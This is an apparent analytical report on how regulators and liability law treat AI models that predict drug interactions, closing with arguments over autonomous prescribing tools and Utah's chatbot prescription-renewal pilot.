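For a high-risk model, FDA may ask, among other things, how the developers established the training labels, kept the test data independent, and estimated the uncertainty of the predictions. Every performance figure needs a confidence interval. If a person takes part in the decision, the company should test the person and the model together. Many developers of drug interaction models would have trouble explaining their labels, because the "safe" pairs are mostly pairs nobody has studied.

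The draft sets no minimum accuracy. It also excludes drug discovery and any office use, such as writing documents, that does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

FDA does not appear to have finalised the framework. In mid-2026, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a 2025 draft, although the agency had already seen more than 500 submissions with AI components. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led the agency-wide work.

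Since November 2026, the FDA has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on its website, under an executive order that applies to all federal agencies (FDA, 2026). Only the vocabulary is changing, and older documents keep the old term, so anyone looking for a final version should search for both terms.

### One model in three roles

Suppose a company has a model that predicts whether a new compound will raise the blood level of other drugs. On compounds unlike those in its training data, it catches 60% of real interactions and clears 75% of harmless compounds. These figures are invented but consistent with the weak results on unseen drugs described earlier.

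The company first uses the model to rank drug pairs for laboratory testing. It has 5,000 pairs and can test 50. If 1% of the pairs interact, 50 tests chosen at random have only about a 40% chance of finding any interaction. If one in ten of the model's top 50 pairs interacts, the laboratory finds five. The model is worth using even though nine in ten of its top choices are wrong, because the laboratory catches the errors. The company needs only to show, on drugs the model has not seen, that high-scoring pairs interact more often than average. The scores do not have to be calibrated probabilities.

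The company might next argue that it can skip a clinical interaction study because the model predicts no interaction. Suppose one in five compounds at this stage really interacts. Among compounds that the model clears, the share that interact is

0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 12%

About one in eight drugs that skipped their study on this basis would therefore reach patients with an unmeasured interaction. In FDA's terms, the influence is high because nothing else supports the conclusion, and the consequence is also high.

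Adding a laboratory screen makes the model a modest addition to the evidence rather than all of it. Suppose the screen misses 5% of real interactions and clears 70% of harmless compounds. Used alone, it leaves a 1.8% chance that a cleared compound interacts. If the model must also clear the compound, and its errors are independent of the screen's, the chance falls to 0.9%. The model may add less than this calculation suggests, because the errors may not be independent. For example, both could miss an interaction caused by a breakdown product.

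The company would have to show that the model rarely misses an interaction before relying on it alone. If the acceptable limit were 5% of interactions missed, the model would need to catch all of about 60 interacting drugs unlike any in its training data, or all but one of more than 90. Under M12, the guideline on interaction studies, some simulations can already replace studies. But reviewers can check the enzyme measurements used in a simulation, whereas they have little to check in a learned score.

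Finally, a software company puts the score on a prescriber's screen. FDA's draft no longer applies, because nobody is submitting evidence about a drug, but its two measures of risk are still useful. No experiment or regulator would catch a wrong score before it affects the patient, so the model has to pass the staged tests described earlier.

| | Ranking laboratory tests | Replacing a clinical study | Warning a prescriber |
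|---|---|---|---|
| Who can catch an error | The laboratory | Regulators, and later doctors and patients | The prescriber or pharmacist, if they check |
| Consequence of an error | A wasted test or a delayed finding | An unmeasured interaction on the market | Injury, or a useful drug withheld |
| Model influence | High, but over a minor decision | High alone, low beside laboratory data | Depends on how much people check |
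| Evidence needed | More hits than random choice on unseen drugs | Very few misses on dissimilar drugs, plus laboratory data | Accuracy on local prescriptions, a silent trial, tests with planted errors and, for major uses, a trial in patients |
| Uncertainty to report | Which pairs are unfamiliar | An interval around the predicted exposure ratio | The share of similar warnings that are correct, the strength of evidence, and abstentions |

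The prescriber's column shows a weakness in the idea of model influence. A developer can rate the influence as medium or low by writing that a pharmacist makes the final decision. But in Lyell's prescribing experiment, few students checked the dangerous medicine in the handbook when the warnings were wrong, so the software had far more influence than that description would suggest. Developers should measure how often users check the advice before claiming low influence.

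### Monitoring medicines after approval

Drug companies and regulators also use AI to process and search reports of side effects. The main guidance comes from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), a non-profit body that the World Health Organization and UNESCO founded in 1949. Its *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, published on 4 December 2025 (CIOMS, *Working Group XIV*), was written by a group of regulators, companies and academics and has no legal force. The draft received more than 1,000 comments from 46 organisations (Durand, 2025, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*).

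CIOMS sets out seven principles. Organisations should match their safeguards to the risk, keep people in charge, test systems under realistic conditions, be open about where they use AI, protect personal data, serve all patient groups fairly, and settle who is responsible for what. The most practical advice is on oversight and testing.

People can oversee a system in three ways. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, the system works by itself while people monitor it. A human in command decides whether and when to use the system. CIOMS expects some human oversight of every major process, and an organisation that wants no oversight should justify this with a risk assessment and put safeguards in place.

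Organisations can begin by reviewing a large share of the output and cut back as the system proves reliable. This saves work, but it makes rare errors hard to find. Suppose a system processes 10,000 reports and makes ten serious errors. If reviewers check a random 2% of the reports, there is an 18% chance that their sample contains any of the ten. CIOMS also warns that people are more likely to overlook very rare errors than frequent ones, so the reviewers could miss an error that was in their sample. One remedy it suggests is to train staff with simulated errors.

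Testing is difficult because the events that matter in drug safety are rare. CIOMS gives the example of duplicate reports, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. If 10% of the reports in a database of one million have a duplicate, a randomly chosen pair has a one in 10 million chance of being duplicates, so sampling pairs at random is not a practical way to build a test set.

Developers therefore add known examples to the test set, which inflates the share of flagged items that are correct, as in the balanced tests described earlier. It can also inflate sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reports describe a drug interaction, and the developers find 60 of them by searching for the word "interaction". The tool catches 57 of those 60, an apparent sensitivity of 95%. The search missed the other 40 because they never use the word, and the tool catches only 10 of them, so its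 true sensitivity is 67%.

The share of correct flags is easier to measure. The developers run the tool on a random sample of reports and have experts judge everything it flags. They have to repeat this when the model changes, and it doesn't show how many reports the tool misses. To find 30 interaction reports in this database by random sampling, experts would have to read about 30,000 reports.

For tools that look for new side effects, CIOMS recommends testing on past safety signals instead of reactions already on drug labels, because people report the two differently. Where a person and the system share the decision, it also wants them tested together, but it has found few such studies in drug safety. These studies are hard to run because experts already know how old signals turned out, so they cannot judge the early reports as if seeing them for the first time.

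### Principles for drug development

In January 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and FDA jointly published ten principles for AI that generates evidence about medicines, from animal studies to monitoring after approval. EMA's two-page *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) says that AI should be human-centred, follow a risk-based approach, meet existing standards and have a clear context of use. Developers should involve experts in both the technology and its use, document their data, and design the model well. They should assess the whole system in proportion to its risk, manage it throughout its life and explain it in plain language.

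These principles contain no thresholds or required tests, so they can't be used to pass or fail a model. They are useful because regulators on both sides of the Atlantic now agree on the outline, which companies can use when planning submissions to both. The principle on performance is the most relevant to drug-interaction tools. It covers the "complete system including human-AI interactions", so a developer who submits only an AUROC would not meet it.

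### When prescribing software counts as a medical device

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is FDA's current guidance on that exclusion. FDA published it on 6 January to replace a 2022 version and reissued it on 29 January. FDA's guidances are recommendations, but the underlying law is binding.

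Software escapes the definition only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record, drug labels or published studies.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- The professional can independently review the basis for the advice, and so does not have to rely primarily on it.

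Traditional interaction checkers fit this description. FDA's examples of software that is not a device include programs that identify interactions from current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources, provided they also meet the fourth condition. The agency suggests that their alerts link directly to the source.

The fourth condition is harder for an interaction model to meet, because when it predicts an interaction that nobody has studied, there is no label or paper to link to. FDA recommends that developers meet the condition by describing the method, the data and the validation results in plain language and noting any missing patient information. Even with all of that, a pharmacist could not check the score for a particular drug pair, because the numbers inside the model don't correspond to anything in pharmacology. On a natural reading of the guidance, a warning based only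 on a model's score is therefore a device.

FDA says software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because the clinician has too little time to review the advice and because of automation bias. It treats software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble differently from software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that FDA has still not defined "time-critical". A clinic doctor could have ten minutes to read the evidence behind an interaction warning, while an emergency doctor who gets the same warning could have almost none.

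A larger gap in FDA's test is that it covers whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice, but not whether they do. Under that test, the students in Lyell's experiment could review every warning, yet most did not. How often users open the source, and whether they then catch the tool's errors, would be better evidence of reliance than the presence of a link.

FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, although it may not enforce the requirements for low-risk products. Chatbots are hard to classify by user because the same product can answer pharmacists, patients and students. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the agency has asked for comments on a "competency-based approach" to devices that use generative AI.

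EU law uses a different test. In a 2017 case about prescribing software, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. This applies whether or not the doctor can review the reasons for its output. A reference tool that only looks up two drug names is usually not a device, because it doesn't use a patient's data.

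Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Many drug interactions could cause harm at either level, so the class depends heavily on what the manufacturer says the software is for. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the device rules, including this classification.

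| Software | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up two drug names in a database | Not a device if a clinician can review the source | Usually not a device |
| Checks a patient's medicines for known interactions | Not a device if a clinician can review the source | Device |
| Shows a doctor a model's score for an unstudied pair | Probably a device | Device if it uses the patient's data |
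| Advises a patient on their own medicines | Device, though FDA may not enforce the rules | Device |

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI that is also a medical device. The duties CIOMS lists for these high-risk systems include good training data, activity logs and human oversight. A company that uses the same model in drug development may face none of these duties, because most AI used with medicines falls outside the high-risk rules, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

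### Who answers for an error

Suppose a patient on rivaroxaban takes prescribed ibuprofen and bleeds. The software may have given no warning because the database editors left out the interaction, the hospital switched off that class of alert, or the patient's record didn't list rivaroxaban. Or the software may have given a warning that the prescriber dismissed. Each explanation points to a different party, and finding out which is correct requires a log of the software version, its settings, the data it received and what appeared on the screen.

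FDA states in the draft framework that a drug company remains responsible for meeting its safety duties whatever technology it uses. A company that fails to report a side effect therefore cannot blame a supplier's model.

In patient care, responsibility usually falls on the clinician first. The US device test reinforces this by exempting software from regulation when the professional can review its advice and use their own judgment. If the advice is wrong, the developer can point to that judgment. The clinician may therefore be blamed for the errors of a tool that no regulator has examined and that they had little time to check.

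The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts more of the burden to developers. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Developers can also be liable for defects introduced by their own updates, which matters for a chatbot that changes every few months.

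Neither approach settles what happens when the tool is right and the clinician ignores it. As tools improve, a clinician who overrides a correct warning may have to explain why, just as one who follows a wrong warning does now. This could lead clinicians to accept every warning, because agreeing with the software is easier to defend than overriding it. Hospitals could reduce the pressure to agree by treating a documented reason for an override as good practice.

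### The case for letting a tool decide

An autonomous tool does not have to be perfect to do better than people working without help. The students in Lyell's experiment missed 49% of dangerous medicines when the checking was off, and the Singapore pharmacists working alone found only 46% of prescribing problems.

Many patients also have no expert to check their prescriptions. A rural clinic may have no pharmacist, and a hospital may have none on duty at 3 a.m. Without a tool's decision, these patients may get no check. A rule requiring a pharmacist to approve every warning would protect patients only where a pharmacist is available.

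The strongest argument for letting a tool decide alone is that people often make poor use of good advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of the red-alert advice, although reviewers judged nearly all of it safe and appropriate. In the 2024 diagnostic trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone did better than physicians who could consult it. Models have improved greatly since then, and there is no reason to think people have become much better at using them.

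Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often they correct the tool and how often they overrule it wrongly. Let a be the share of the tool's warnings that are correct, f the share of wrong warnings that the reviewer dismisses, and s the share of correct warnings that the reviewer dismisses. If both errors are equally bad, the review improves the result when

f × (1 − a) > s × a

The Shanghai pharmacists dismissed 10 of 15 false alarms and only one of 62 correct warnings. At those rates, review helps until about 97.6% of warnings are correct. But the share of false alarms that reviewers dismiss is likely to fall as false alarms become rarer, because reviewers expect fewer of them. If they dismissed only one false alarm in five, the threshold would drop to about 92.5%. The people in the Kenyan trial ignored good advice much more often than the pharmacists, so their threshold would be far lower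 still.

Some software already decides alone in a sense, because when an interaction checker shows no warning, usually nobody reviews the pair. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, the tool flags 585 for human attention and passes the other 9,415 without any. People who oppose autonomy but defend the current system are therefore defending one in which software already makes most of the decisions.

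### The case against

Interaction models do worst on drugs that were not in their training data, such as new ones, and their confidence falls much less than their accuracy. An autonomous tool would therefore make its worst mistakes with the least warning, on the drugs where doctors have the least experience to catch them. Developers could make the tool abstain on unfamiliar drugs, but that only helps if it can pass the case to a person, and an unstaffed clinic has no one to take it.

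The tool may also lack decisive facts. The patient may buy ibuprofen without a prescription, have worse kidney function than at the last blood test, or have taken the same combination safely for years. A tool that works only from the record cannot detect these gaps. A pharmacist or a well-designed chatbot can ask the patient, but many patients cannot name all their medicines.

Stopping a medicine can also do harm. The warfarin trial described earlier is the closest test of software that overrules prescribers, because its warning blocked the order. The rule was correct about the interaction, but the warning disrupted four patients' treatment. The rule could not take into account how badly a particular patient needed the antibiotic.

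A pharmacist who is wrong about one drug pair affects the patients of one pharmacy, and a colleague may notice, whereas a model with the same error repeats it in every hospital that uses it. An update can also introduce such an error overnight. So a model can have a lower average error rate than a pharmacist and still harm far more patients in the worst case.

Letting a tool decide alone also raises the question of who is answerable for harm. A patient harmed by a pharmacist can get an explanation, and a professional body can stop that pharmacist from practising. Supporters of autonomy can reply that a developer could carry insurance and lose its permission to operate. That is reasonable, but it depends on someone having agreed to those terms before the harm occurs.

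Much of this disagreement is about which decisions to hand over to a tool. A tool that wrongly orders an extra blood test when a patient on warfarin starts an antibiotic does little harm, but one that wrongly stops an anticoagulant could kill the patient. The objections about unseen drugs and missing facts are much weaker for familiar medicines, long-standing patients and decisions that someone can reverse the next day.

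### Prescription renewals in Utah

Repeat prescriptions come close to that description. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that waives some state rules so that a chatbot from the company Doctronic can renew them without a doctor's approval, after asking patients about their health and medicines.

The system can only renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, from a list of about 190 common drugs that excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class alone, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The company took out malpractice insurance for the system, which gives an injured patient someone to claim against.

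Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plan matched the doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. The figure comes from the company, and urgent care is a different task from prescription renewal, where the main danger is that something has changed since the first prescription. Agreement also does not show that either the system or the doctor was right.

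Even if doctors find no harmful renewal among the 250 they review, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, or about one in 83. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, Utah would need about 30,000 renewals without a harmful one, and someone would have to follow up the patients to check. Harm from drug interactions would be among the hardest to find, because if a patient started a new medicine elsewhere and did not mention it to the chatbot, the renewal would look routine until the patient bled.
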